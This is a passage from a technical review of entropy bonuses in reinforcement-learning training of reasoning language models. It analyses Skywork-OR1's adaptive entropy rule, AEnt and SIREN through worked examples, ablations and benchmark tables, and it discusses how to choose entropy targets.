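The table applies two versions of the rule to the same eight invented readings. In real training, the bonus would influence the later readings. The first version keeps $c_k$ from going below zero, and the second lets it go negative.

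| Step | Entropy | $c_k$, limited at 0 | $\lambda_k$ | $c_k$, no limit | $\lambda_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | −0.005 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.005 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

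In the version with the limit, entropy first drops below the target at step 2, but the stored coefficient is still zero, so the bonus starts only at step 3. A dip that lasts for a single reading would get no bonus. At step 5, entropy is recovering, but the bonus still gets stronger because the rule depends only on whether the reading is above or below the target. The bonus disappears at step 6 and is back at 0.015 at step 7.

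### The missing lower limit

He and colleagues' formula has no lower limit, so it corresponds to the last two columns. Taken literally, it makes the coefficient negative at steps 2 and 3, so training would reduce entropy when it is already too low. He and colleagues can't have intended this, since they state elsewhere that the applied coefficient is never negative.

There are two obvious repairs. One is to stop the stored coefficient at zero, as in the middle columns. The other is to let it go negative and replace only a negative $\lambda_k$ by zero, which is riskier. Suppose entropy starts at 0.3 nats and takes 200 steps to fall to the target. The stored coefficient is then −1, and it takes another 200 low readings to bring it back to zero. Entropy could collapse completely in that time. (Control engineers call this integrator windup, and the usual remedy is a limit on the stored value.)

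The released code would show which version the team ran. *Skywork Open Reasoner Series* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) announced that the full training code is public, and the European Open Source AI Index links to the training script for the 32B model. Anyone who reimplements the rule from the formula alone should add a lower limit.

### How the rule behaves as a controller

The stored coefficient rises by 0.005 whether entropy is 0.199 or 0.01, but in soft actor-critic the change is proportional to the shortfall. Shen also uses proportional changes, but only when entropy leaves a band, and keeps the coefficient between a lower and an upper limit. *EntroPIC*, a method for stabilising entropy over long training runs, sets a weight from the current gap between entropy and its target plus the sum of all earlier gaps.

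As written, the Skywork rule has no upper limit on the coefficient either. One hundred low entropy readings in a row would bring the stored coefficient to 0.5, five times the value at which Zhang, Yuan and colleagues saw accuracy drop suddenly. But this growth is useful because a nearly certain policy barely responds to a small bonus, and the trainers don't know in advance how large a coefficient it needs. The coefficient keeps growing until entropy responds.

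If a coefficient is large enough to move a collapsed policy, it may be far too strong by the time entropy is back near the target. In the two-token example from earlier, the same coefficient pushes about 300 times harder at 0.2 nats than at a logit gap of 10, where the policy is almost certain. The stored value falls by only 0.005 per high reading, so it can stay too strong for a long time. The switch limits the damage by removing the whole bonus at the first reading above 0.2.

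The switch probably also explains why the step size doesn't make entropy explode. The stored coefficient can't go below zero, so its smallest positive value is 0.005. In the fixed-coefficient sweep, entropy exploded at that value and even at a tenth of it, but a fixed coefficient acts at every step, whatever the entropy. If the rule applies 0.005 on one step in 20, the average coefficient is 0.00025, which is between the value that was too weak in the sweep (0.0001) and the lowest value at which entropy exploded (0.0005). This average is only a rough guide, because the optimiser rescales each step and a large bonus on a few steps doesn't have the same effect as a small bonus on many.

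How firmly the entropy target of 0.2 acts as a floor depends on the strength of the pressure toward collapse. When the pressure is weak, the stored coefficient keeps returning to its limit of zero, and entropy can stay above the target most of the time. When the pressure is strong enough that the bonus is always needed, the target is closer to a median than to a minimum, and entropy should be below it about as often as above it. This is because the coefficient rises and falls by the same amount, so it can stay level over a long period only if low and high readings are about equally common.

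Skywork-OR1's adaptive control sets no upper limit on entropy. Above the target, the bonus is off and only the reward can bring entropy down. Soft actor-critic has the same one-sided constraint, but its reward normally pushes entropy down. After an entropy explosion in a language model, the reward may be too weak to do that. The rule can stop an explosion that the bonus has just begun, but it can't reverse one that is well under way or one with another cause, such as an upper clipping limit that is too high.

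### The ablation with four updates per batch

He and colleagues tested the rule by comparing two runs. The run with no entropy bonus collapsed, while the run that used the rule with a target of 0.2 did not. Both started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and sampled 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, with a context length of about 16,000 tokens. They then took four gradient steps, each on 16 prompts.

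Without the rule, entropy fell to very low values within a few training steps, and test scores then no longer improved consistently. With the rule, entropy didn't collapse and test scores were higher. Each score was an average over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. He and colleagues show the result as curves and don't give final scores for either run.

Entropy fell quickly without the rule, so this result also suggests that windup didn't delay the bonus for long, at least in this run.

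The experiment compares an adaptive bonus with no bonus. It doesn't include a fixed coefficient, so it can't show that adjusting the coefficient was necessary. Moderate clip-higher settings without a bonus also prevented entropy collapse and raised scores in the same setup.

The training of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B provides better evidence for the adjustment itself. Its second stage used the adaptive rule but started from the same model as the fixed-coefficient sweep, with the same length limit and number of gradient steps. Entropy generally stayed above 0.2 for 1,000 training steps, and none of the five fixed coefficients produced this result. The comparison isn't exact, because the released model's batches were four times larger than those in the sweep, but it is the closest the Skywork experiments come to testing adaptive against fixed coefficients.

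In the ablation, adaptive entropy control prevented collapse, but entropy remained unstable. He et al. advise against the method when the number of gradient steps per batch is large, though they consider entropy acceptably stable with one or two steps. They suspect that the full-vocabulary bonus causes the instability.

That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and timing may also contribute. The rule uses one entropy reading per batch. With four gradient steps per batch, entropy can move through four updates instead of one before the coefficient can change or the bonus can switch off. If the coefficient is already too large, this delay increases the overshoot. Taking a reading after every gradient step would help separate the two explanations because it would shorten the delay while still applying the bonus to the whole vocabulary.

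The rule is least reliable in off-policy training, where protection against collapse is needed most. Trainers still have a reason to use off-policy updates, because extra gradient steps add almost no time. In He and colleagues' runs on the same 32 GPUs, 1,000 training steps took 116 hours with one gradient step per batch and 118 hours with four. Generating the responses took about three quarters of the time in both cases. Some systems also generate responses and update the model at the same time, so they can't avoid off-policy updates.

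### What the other experiments add

He and colleagues also tested staged training, truncated responses, sampling temperature and the KL penalty, but they used adaptive entropy control in every arm of those experiments, so the results can't show what it contributes.

On an early version of the 32B model, He and colleagues compared sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, both with an entropy target of 0.2. The run at 0.6 learned more slowly. Their account of entropy in that run is hard to follow. In the plot's caption, they write that the adaptive rule kept entropy at around 0.2, but in the text they describe low-temperature runs that begin with extremely low entropy or reach nearly zero within about 100 steps.

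If the caption applies to both runs, they learned at different rates even though the rule kept their entropy at similar levels. If the text applies, the rule failed to keep entropy above the floor at the lower temperature, or took too long to do so. Either way, setting a target of 0.2 didn't make up for a poor choice of temperature.

### How the team used it in the released models

All three released models were trained with an entropy target of 0.2 nats, a sampling temperature of 1, a clipping limit of 0.2 and no KL penalty. The early stages of training used a short context length to reduce the compute per step.

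| Model | Training steps | Context length | Prompts × responses per batch | Gradient steps per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 0–740 | 8K | 256 × 16 | 2 |
| | 740–1,740 | 16K | 256 × 16 | 2 |
| | 1,740–2,080 | 32K | 256 × 16 | 2 |
| | 2,080–2,160 | 32K | 128 × 64 | 2 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0–660 | 16K | 256 × 16 | 1 |
| | 660–1,320 | 32K | 160 × 32 | 1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0–760 | 16K | 256 × 16 | 1 |
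| | 760–1,130 | 24K | 160 × 32 | 1 |

They released the two 7B models from the last step listed and the 32B model from step 1,000.

He and colleagues trained the maths model first, before they fully understood how off-policy updates speed up entropy collapse, and they took two gradient steps per batch. They credit adaptive entropy control with preventing a collapse that would otherwise have hurt the model. Over 4,320 gradient steps, the model's entropy generally stayed above the target in every stage, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily. This run was much longer than the ablation.

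For the other two models, they switched to on-policy training and kept the rule. They don't show either model's entropy, or the coefficient for any run. On-policy training lowers entropy only gradually even without a bonus, so the rule may have been active for much of the training or hardly at all, and a plot of $\lambda_k$ would show which.

### Did the rule improve the final scores?

The released models are much better than the ones they started from. Skywork (2025), the team's employer, had also published preview versions in April 2025, whose scores are a useful comparison. The table also includes the on-policy run without entropy control that He and colleagues used as the baseline in their experiments on collapse.

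| Model | Adaptive control | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (starting model) | – | 55.5 | 39.2 | 37.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | yes | 69.8 | 52.3 | 43.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview | yes | 63.6 | 45.8 | 43.9 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | yes | 70.2 | 54.6 | 47.6 |
| On-policy 7B baseline | no | 69.2 | 53.3 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (starting model) | – | 72.9 | 59.0 | 57.2 |
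| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | yes | 79.7 | 69.0 | 63.9 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | yes | 82.2 | 73.3 | 63.0 |

The AIME scores are avg@32 and the LiveCodeBench scores avg@4, except for the baseline, which has avg@8 and pass@1. (The abstract of the Skywork-OR1 report puts the 32B model's average gain at 15.0 points, from 57.8 to 72.8. But the starting model's three scores in the table average 63.0, which makes the gain 9.8 points.)

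The gains over the starting models can't be credited to the rule alone, because the recipe also included new training data, two kinds of difficulty filtering and staged training. Skywork lists adaptive entropy control in the preview models' recipe too, so its presence can't explain the 7B model's improvement from the preview to the final release, which was 6.6 points on AIME 2024 and 8.8 on AIME 2025.

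The baseline run, which did not use adaptive entropy control, is the closest comparison for the released model, Skywork-OR1-7B. It started from the same 7B model and used the same general pipeline, with on-policy updates and no entropy bonus. Skywork-OR1-7B scored 1.0 point higher than the baseline on AIME 2024 and 1.3 points higher on AIME 2025, but 2.9 points lower on LiveCodeBench. The baseline averaged 57.7 across the three tests, and the released model averaged 57.5.

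The two runs differ in several other ways:

- **Training steps.** The baseline took 2,700 training steps, and the released model took 1,320.
- **Batch size.** The baseline used 1,024 responses per step. The released model used 4,096 and later 5,120, which adds up to about 6.1 million responses, against 2.8 million for the baseline.
- **Context length.** The baseline stayed at 16,000 tokens throughout. The released model switched to 32,000 for the second half of its training.

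Most of these differences should have favoured the released model. In separate experiments, He and colleagues found that more prompts per batch and more responses per prompt improved test scores for similar training time. The released model had both, along with a longer limit, but only matched the baseline. This makes it hard to argue that the rule added much to on-policy training at this size. However, the baseline took twice as many gradient steps, and nobody has run the released configuration without the rule, so the other differences could be hiding a modest benefit.

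The difference in scoring methods shouldn't favour either side, because avg@8 and avg@32 estimate the same quantity, as do pass@1 and avg@4. It does add noise, and the noise is large compared with the gaps on AIME. If $p$ is the model's chance of solving a given problem and $p(1-p)$ averages 0.1 over the 30 problems, the standard error from sampling answers is about 2.0 points for avg@8 and 1.0 point for avg@32. A difference between the two then has a standard error of about 2.3 points, more than twice the gap on AIME 2024. This doesn't include variation between training runs.

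The larger gap, on LiveCodeBench, goes against the rule. It may also be noise, particularly since pass@1 uses a single answer per problem. But there is no strong reason to expect higher entropy to help equally on every test, since Jin and colleagues found that its relation to scores depends on the task and the metric.

This is consistent with the ablation. With four off-policy steps per batch, entropy collapsed quickly and the rule helped. With on-policy updates, there was no collapse to prevent, and a run without the rule did just as well. The maths model falls between these cases because it was trained with two steps per batch. He and colleagues saw rapid collapse in other two-step runs that had no bonus, so the rule may well have mattered for the maths model, but they didn't train a matching model without it.

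The Skywork-OR1 report also gives only one run of each configuration. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can end up a few points apart, so without repeats it is unclear how much of the ablation's gain would recur. Every controlled run whose settings are listed used an entropy target of 0.2 nats, so the results don't show whether 0.1 or 0.4 would have been better, or whether coding needs a different target from maths. The European Open Source AI Index found no peer-reviewed version of the report.

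The effect of adaptive entropy control at 32 billion parameters is unknown. Skywork-OR1-32B scores highest of the three models, but there is no 32B run without adaptive entropy control to compare it with, not even a loosely matched one like the 7B baseline. Training time is a likely reason, since 1,000 steps at that size took 309 hours.

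## Does the bonus work better when it covers only plausible or important tokens?

Skywork-OR1's entropy was unstable, and He and colleagues suspected this was because the bonus covered the whole vocabulary. Two methods from September 2025 apply the bonus to fewer tokens. AEnt, by Shen, ignores the least likely tokens at each position. SIREN, by Jiang and colleagues, keeps only the most likely tokens and also skips positions where entropy is low. Both beat a fixed, unrestricted bonus on maths tests by roughly two to five points on average. But the ablations in both papers suggest that adjusting the bonus's strength, rather than restricting it to fewer tokens, kept entropy stable.

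### How much entropy do the unlikely tokens supply?

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.09, and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over all the others, about 0.00000007 each. Those other tokens hold 1% of the probability but contribute 0.165 of the position's 0.477 nats of entropy, or 35%.

A restricted bonus picks a set $K(s)$ of tokens to keep, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes entropy from those:

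$$\tilde\pi(v\mid s)=\frac{\pi(v\mid s)}{\sum_{u\in K(s)}\pi(u\mid s)},\qquad \tilde H(s)=-\sum_{v\in K(s)}\tilde\pi(v\mid s)\log\tilde\pi(v\mid s).$$

The result depends heavily on how many tokens stay in:

| Tokens kept | Number | Entropy (nats) | Part from the unlikely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,000 | 0.477 | 0.165 |
| Likeliest 67% | 100,500 | 0.420 | 0.111 |
| Likeliest 2% | 3,000 | 0.308 | 0.003 |
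| The two plausible ones | 2 | 0.305 | 0 |

Changing the logit of a dropped token does not change $\tilde H$, so the bonus no longer raises that logit directly. The logit can still rise indirectly through the model's shared weights.

### How AEnt works

AEnt drops a fixed share $p$ of the vocabulary at each position, starting with the least likely tokens. In the released code, Ant Group's *AEnt*, $p$ is a share of the number of tokens, not of the probability. Shen used $p=0.33$ and $p=0.25$ for the main experiments, so the bonus still covered about 100,000 tokens or more.

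The second part of AEnt adjusts $\lambda$ after each round of sampling and updating:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\Big(\lambda+\beta\max(\tilde H_{\text{low}}-\tilde H,\,0)-\beta\max(\tilde H-\tilde H_{\text{high}},\,0),\ \lambda_{\min},\ \lambda_{\max}\Big).$$

Here $\tilde H$ is the measured restricted entropy, $\tilde H_{\text{low}}$ and $\tilde H_{\text{high}}$ are the edges of the target band, and $\beta$ sets how fast the coefficient moves. Shen tested three models:

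| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 7,500 from MATH | 40,000 from OpenR1-Math | 6,144 from DeepMath |
| Share of vocabulary dropped | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Entropy band (nats) | 0.15–0.24 | 0.35–0.62 | 0–0.3 |
| Starting $\lambda$ | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| Limits on $\lambda$ | 0.0006–0.009 | 0.00004–0.001 | 0.0006–0.005 |
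| $\beta$ | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| First adjustment | third pass over the data | second pass | third pass |
| Response limit (tokens) | 3,072 | 7,168 | 3,072 |

In the first setting, if the restricted entropy stays at 0.10 nats, 0.05 below the band, $\lambda$ rises by 0.0001 per round and takes 70 rounds to go from 0.002 to its upper limit. Skywork-OR1's rule changes its coefficient by 0.005 at every reading, five times the highest $\lambda$ that AEnt allows for the distilled model.

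The two rules also differ once entropy is high enough. Skywork-OR1 switches the bonus off. AEnt keeps $\lambda$ unchanged while entropy is inside the band and lowers it gradually above the band, but never to zero, so some bonus remains even when entropy is too high.

In the 7B setting, the lower edge of the entropy range is zero. Entropy can't be negative, so it never falls below that edge and the rule never raises $\lambda$. Because the coefficient can only stay at 0.002 or drop, we can't learn from the 7B run whether raising it can stop a policy from collapsing.

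AEnt replaces one setting with eight: the share of tokens to drop, the two edges of the entropy band, the coefficient's starting value and two limits, a learning rate and a starting time. Ant Group's notes on the code list the coefficient, the share and the band as the most important. Shen used bands that don't overlap and starting coefficients that differ almost sevenfold for the two 1.5B models, so the adaptive rule didn't remove the need to tune for each model.

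### AEnt's scores and costs

Shen compared AEnt with plain GRPO and with GRPO plus an ordinary fixed bonus. The scores are percentages, averaged over four answers per problem. The last column is the unweighted mean over AIME 2024, AMC 2023, Minerva, OlympiadBench and two sets from MATH.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | Mean of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 19.2 | 45.0 |
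| | Fixed bonus | 16.7 | 45.2 |
| | AEnt | 21.7 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 36.7 | 61.6 |
| | Fixed bonus | 34.2 | 62.5 |
| | AEnt | 39.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 25.0 | 51.4 |
| | Fixed bonus | 21.4 | 51.5 |
| | AEnt | 25.8 | 54.2 |

AEnt had the best mean for all three models. It lost only on MATH-500 for the first model and AMC 2023 for the third, and it tied with the fixed bonus on Minerva for the second.

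The AIME differences are too small to be strong evidence. With four answers to each of 30 problems, AEnt got three more of the 120 answers right than GRPO for both 1.5B models, and GRPO got three more right than the fixed bonus. Each of these gaps is 2.5 points, while the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 4 points, by the same rough estimate of sampling noise as in the Skywork-OR1 comparison. The means over six tests are less noisy, and the differences are in the same direction each time.

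The comparison may overstate AEnt's advantage for two reasons. First, Shen evaluated the checkpoint with the highest average test score from each run, so the results reflect lucky fluctuations as well as typical performance. Second, Shen reported only one coefficient for the fixed bonus, 0.002 for both Qwen models. The usable range of fixed coefficients tends to be narrow, so a better-tuned baseline could have closed part of the gap.

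AEnt also costs more per step but needs fewer steps to reach a given score:

| GPU hours | GRPO | Fixed bonus | AEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: update, per step | 0.234 | 0.253 | 0.256 |
| To reach GRPO's best score | 57 | 49 | 35 |
| To reach its own best score | 57 | 52 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: update, per step | 0.303 | 0.316 | 0.324 |
| To reach GRPO's best score | 237 | 215 | 186 |
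| To reach its own best score | 237 | 238 | 275 |

AEnt matched GRPO's best result in 39% less time on the first model and 22% less on the second, then kept improving for longer. (Yang and colleagues describe the restricted entropy as a way to reduce the cost of computing entropy over the full vocabulary. Shen's measurements point slightly the other way, since finding the tokens to drop is extra work, and AEnt's longer responses add to the bill.)

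### Which part of AEnt helped?

Shen ran AEnt once with its adaptive coefficient and once with a constant one, keeping the restricted entropy in both. The test scores were about the same. With the constant coefficient, entropy rose sharply in the middle of training and responses became long and repetitive, and the adaptive coefficient prevented both problems.

So the adaptive rule stabilised training and shortened the responses, but didn't make the model more accurate. In the main MATH runs, GRPO and the fixed bonus stopped improving at around step 175, when GRPO's entropy had fallen almost to zero and the fixed-bonus run's had begun to swing widely. AEnt's entropy stayed steady and its score kept rising. Shen takes this as a sign that steady entropy allowed the further learning, but that explanation fits poorly with the ablation, in which a run with unsteady entropy scored just as well.

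Dropping a third of the vocabulary restricts the bonus very little, so the restriction is a weak explanation for the higher scores, even if adaptation didn't raise them. The highest possible entropy falls from 11.92 to 11.52 nats, and in the one-step example with a single right token, the coefficient at which entropy explodes rises by only about 3.5%. Shen's bound on the harm from a bonus, which depends on the logarithm of the vocabulary size, shrinks by about as much. In a real model the dropped third matters even less than in the worked example, because the tail isn't flat and the bottom third has almost none of its probability. A mid-training blow-up under a constant coefficient is about what we'd expect from such a weak restriction.

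That leaves the gain in accuracy without a good explanation, and the 7B run is even harder to explain. Its coefficient started at the same 0.002 as the fixed bonus and could only fall, so AEnt differed from the baseline only by a mild restriction and perhaps a weaker bonus, yet it scored 2.7 points higher. Shen suggests that AEnt prevented an early collapse of entropy, but a weaker bonus wouldn't normally do that. Variation between runs could explain the gain, since Shen reports no repeats with other random seeds for the language models. However, AEnt beat the baselines with several different values of $p$ in a second ablation, which is some evidence against pure chance. Shen advises raising $p$ until performance starts to drop.

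### How SIREN works

SIREN restricts the bonus much more tightly, in two steps. The first step masks out all tokens at each position except the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a cutoff, as in top-p sampling. In the example above, a cutoff of 0.95 would keep only the two plausible tokens.

The second is a mask on positions. SIREN ranks the positions within each response by their restricted entropy and applies the bonus only to the highest-ranked ones. Jiang and colleagues' reason is that most tokens merely fill out a sentence, while a small number with high entropy steer the reasoning. (The paper gives no numerical value for either cutoff.)

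SIREN then replaces the usual bonus with a penalty for leaving a reference level:

$$J_{\text{total}}=J-\beta\,(\bar H-H_a)^2.$$

$\bar H$ is the average restricted entropy over the selected positions, and the anchor $H_a$ is the value of $\bar H$ at the first training step. Here $\beta$ is the weight on SIREN's penalty and is unrelated to AEnt's $\beta$. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues disagree with anchoring entropy at its initial level and argue that it may need to settle somewhat lower.

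The squared penalty is an adaptive bonus in disguise. Its gradient is

$$2\beta\,(H_a-\bar H)\,\nabla\bar H,$$

so it acts like an ordinary bonus on the selected tokens with $\lambda=2\beta(H_a-\bar H)$. At the start of training, that coefficient is zero. With $\beta=0.005$, it reaches 0.001 once entropy has fallen 0.1 nats below the anchor, and 0.005 after a fall of 0.5 nats. Above the anchor it turns negative, and SIREN then pushes entropy down, which neither Skywork-OR1's rule nor AEnt can do.

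Unlike those two rules, SIREN has no stored coefficient that keeps growing while entropy is low. Its bonus is zero at the anchor, so if the reward keeps pushing entropy down, entropy should settle at a lower level, where the shortfall is large enough for the bonus to balance the reward. The training curves are consistent with this. With $\beta=0.005$, entropy stayed high early on, rose slightly between steps 50 and 80, and then declined to a stable level above those of the runs with the ordinary bonus and with no bonus. With $\beta=0.001$, the same pressure would have required a shortfall five times as large, and SIREN hardly controlled entropy.

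### SIREN's results

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 46,000 problems from OpenR1-Math. Each round sampled 8 responses to each of 128 prompts and took 16 gradient steps on them, which made training far more off-policy than in Skywork-OR1. The experiment used no KL penalty and an upper clipping limit of 0.28. The underlying algorithm was Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards.

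In this setup, an ordinary bonus with $\lambda=0.005$ had made entropy explode by step 40, or 640 gradient steps in, while $\lambda=0.001$ had not. Jiang and colleagues used 0.001 for their ordinary-bonus baseline, but they say it did little to control entropy, so they compared SIREN with a bonus that was too weak to work. They report no results for coefficients between the two values, where a fixed bonus might have done better.

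They scored the models by Avg@k, which is the mean accuracy, as before, and Maj@k, which is the accuracy of the most common of $k$ answers to each problem. The table gives means over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH500 and OlympiadBench, and it includes the versions of SIREN with parts removed.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with | Maj@k | Avg@k |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary bonus, $\lambda=0.001$ | 49.2 | 44.5 |
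| Anchor only | 52.3 | 43.6 |
| Anchor and position mask | 49.2 | 43.1 |
| Anchor and token mask | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| Both masks, no anchor | 44.3 | 30.6 |
| SIREN (anchor and both masks) | 54.6 | 46.1 |

SIREN beat the ordinary bonus by 5.4 points on majority-vote accuracy (maj@k) but by only 1.6 on average accuracy (avg@k). This may be partly because varied wrong answers split the vote, so a right answer can win with a smaller share. Among four other entropy-based methods, the best scored 49.8 on maj@k and 44.5 on avg@k.

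SIREN's main result is a gain of 6.6 points in maj@32 over the best baseline on both AIME tests, which is two more problems solved out of 30 on each. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 was 28.4% with SIREN and 28.0% with the ordinary bonus. Jiang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run by its accuracy on the test sets themselves.

The gains were smaller on two other models. SIREN beat the better of the two baselines by 2.4 points on maj@k and 0.7 points on avg@k for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and by 2.8 points on maj@k and 1.4 points on avg@k for Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its pass@k lead over the baselines grew with $k$ on the easier tests. It had the highest pass@256 on AIME 2025 but fell slightly behind some of the baselines on AIME 2024.

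In SIREN's ablation with both masks but no anchor, entropy rose far too high even though Jiang and colleagues had lowered the coefficient to 0.0001. An unrestricted bonus with a coefficient ten times as large had not made entropy explode in the same setup. Averaging explains some of the difference, because SIREN divides by the number of selected positions. If the mask kept a fifth of the positions, each would get five times the weight, but the effective coefficient would still be only 0.0005, half the unrestricted coefficient.

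The token mask doesn't limit entropy, because the set it keeps grows as the distribution flattens. When two tokens share nearly all the probability, a cutoff of 0.95 keeps only those two. Once updates to shared weights raise the other tokens' total probability above 5%, some of them enter the set, and the bonus starts to raise them as well. At a uniform distribution over 150,000 tokens, the mask would keep 142,500. AEnt keeps a fixed number of tokens, but that number is two thirds of the vocabulary, so entropy can still become high without the set growing.

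The anchor's effect is large enough to trust, unlike the separate effects of the masks. Adding both masks to the anchor raised maj@k by 2.3 points and avg@k by 2.5, but adding either one alone lowered maj@k by about 3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the masks work only in combination. That could be true, but there is no obvious reason why a position mask should hurt without a token mask and help with one, and differences of this size could also come from chance variation between runs.

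These two papers thus give only weak support to He and colleagues' suspicion about the full vocabulary. Restricted bonuses were associated with higher scores, but entropy still grew out of control in both papers when nothing adjusted the bonus's strength.

### What if the useful token ranks low?

Both methods assume that the model already ranks the useful alternatives highly. This is reasonable for most positions, because pre-training has taught the model which words fit. The 50,000 tokens that AEnt drops would almost never be sampled, and an ordinary bonus barely moves their logits, so excluding them loses almost nothing but also changes little.

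A tighter token mask is more likely to exclude useful tokens. Suppose two approaches to a problem start with different words, with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06. With a cutoff of 0.95, the mask keeps both, and the restricted entropy is 0.227 nats. If training moves the probabilities to 0.96 and 0.04, the first word passes the cutoff by itself. The restricted entropy drops to zero and the bonus at that position vanishes, while an ordinary bonus would still act on an entropy of 0.168 nats. The position mask favours high-entropy positions, so it makes the second approach even less likely to get any help. SIREN can therefore keep probability spread across several tokens where the model is still uncertain, but it helps little where the model is confident and wrong.

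The experiments hardly test this case. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, Jiang and colleagues built an easier dataset and removed every problem that neither its instruction-tuned version nor larger models of the same family could solve. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and only on maths, and they list both as limitations. Neither paper measures how highly the tokens favoured after training had ranked before it.

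Shen's artificial problem with 100,000 actions comes closest. The restricted bonus still helped there with 5 optimal actions or 1, when an ordinary bonus no longer did. Shen restricted the bonus far more tightly than in the language-model runs, keeping 2,000 actions when 10 or 15 were optimal, 1,500 for 5, and 300 for 1. The optimal actions also had higher starting logits on average, which builds part of the assumption into the test. Even so, a lone optimal action had only about a 4% chance of starting among the 300 that Shen kept (a random action had 0.3%). So in most runs the bonus can't have supported the optimal action from the beginning. It more likely helped by keeping the policy from settling on mediocre actions, which left more time to find the optimal one.

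High entropy is also an imperfect sign of an important choice, since a position can have high entropy simply because there are many ways to phrase the same step. The words SIREN selected most often include "To" and "Consider", which may well open a new line of reasoning, but also "The", "product" and "value". Yang and colleagues argue that the bonus should act on individual tokens, and that its placement matters as much as its size. But even a bonus on well-chosen tokens may change the wording of a solution without changing its strategy.

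Shen proposes grouping similar tokens before computing entropy. An even split between "so", "thus" and "therefore" has an entropy of 1.10 nats, which the bonus currently rewards. If the three counted as one token, the split would have zero entropy and earn no bonus, and the bonus would go to positions where the continuations differ in meaning. Shen leaves this to future work. It would require deciding at every position which tokens mean the same thing.

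## How should the target be chosen, and how should training track it?

Entropy targets for language models have ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 nats per token, a few per cent of the maximum. Changing only the target usually changed average accuracy by a percentage point or two, and higher targets tended to favour pass@k, so a roughly right target seems good enough. Adaptive rules keep entropy steadier than a fixed coefficient does, but it is less clear that gains in accuracy come from tracking a target.

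### Why the classic target is far too high

Soft actor-critic adjusts its entropy coefficient until entropy meets a target, and Christodoulou's version for discrete actions sets that target at a fixed fraction of $\log|A|$. If the fraction is 0.98, an agent with 18 actions must keep 2.83 nats of entropy out of a maximum of 2.89. A language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would have to keep 11.7 nats, the entropy of a uniform choice among about 118,000 tokens. For comparison, 0.2 nats is the entropy of a uniform choice among 1.2 tokens.

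Using a smaller fraction of $\log|A|$ doesn't fix the formula. Targets of 0.2 to 0.4 nats are 1.7% to 3.4% of the maximum, but those percentages are arbitrary because vocabulary size mostly reflects how the developers split text into tokens. Adding another 150,000 tokens that never fit anywhere would raise $\log|A|$ by 0.69 nats without giving the model any new sensible choices.

### Constants, fractions and bands

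The simplest alternative is a hand-picked constant, such as the 0.2 nats that He and colleagues used for Skywork-OR1. Constants from different papers are hard to compare because entropy depends on the sampling temperature. *EntroPIC* uses a target of 0.1 nats in its main runs, which sample at a temperature of 0.6. A choice between two tokens that has 0.1 nats of entropy at that temperature has about 0.3 nats at a temperature of 1. EntroPIC's target may therefore require more entropy than Skywork-OR1's at the same temperature, even though the number is half as large.

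Entropy before training also varied greatly with the base model, the dataset and the temperature in measurements by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues. The maths model that Jin and colleagues trained started at 0.37 nats, so a floor of 0.2 would let it lose almost half of its entropy. If a model started at 0.15, the same floor would push its entropy up from the first step.

A relative target avoids both problems. Jiang and colleagues anchored SIREN to the entropy at the first training step, while Zhang and colleagues use 40% of it, which would be 0.15 nats for Jin and colleagues' model. But a relative target can be too low when training restarts from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. If the model's entropy has collapsed to 0.018 nats, a 40% target is 0.007 nats, and the controller will preserve the collapse. Even without a collapse, a three-stage run would end with a target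 of 6.4% of the original entropy if the trainers remeasured the starting entropy at each stage.

Using an entropy band, as AEnt does, keeps small fluctuations from changing the coefficient, but trainers must then tune two limits for each model instead of one target.

### Coefficients that depend on difficulty

Zhang and colleagues developed Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER) in response to their sweep on Qwen3-4B-Base, in which larger coefficients improved accuracy on competition problems and reduced it on school maths. They concluded that hard problems need more exploration. Responses also became longer as the coefficient rose, so the sweep doesn't show whether the hard problems benefited from more varied attempts or just from more reasoning.

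AER gives each prompt $q$ its own entropy coefficient. Let $g(q)$ be the share of sampled responses that are right, $g_0$ a difficulty threshold and $c_t$ a scale that all prompts share. Then

$$\lambda_t(q)=c_t\,\frac{\max\big(0,\ g_0-g(q)\big)}{g_0}.$$

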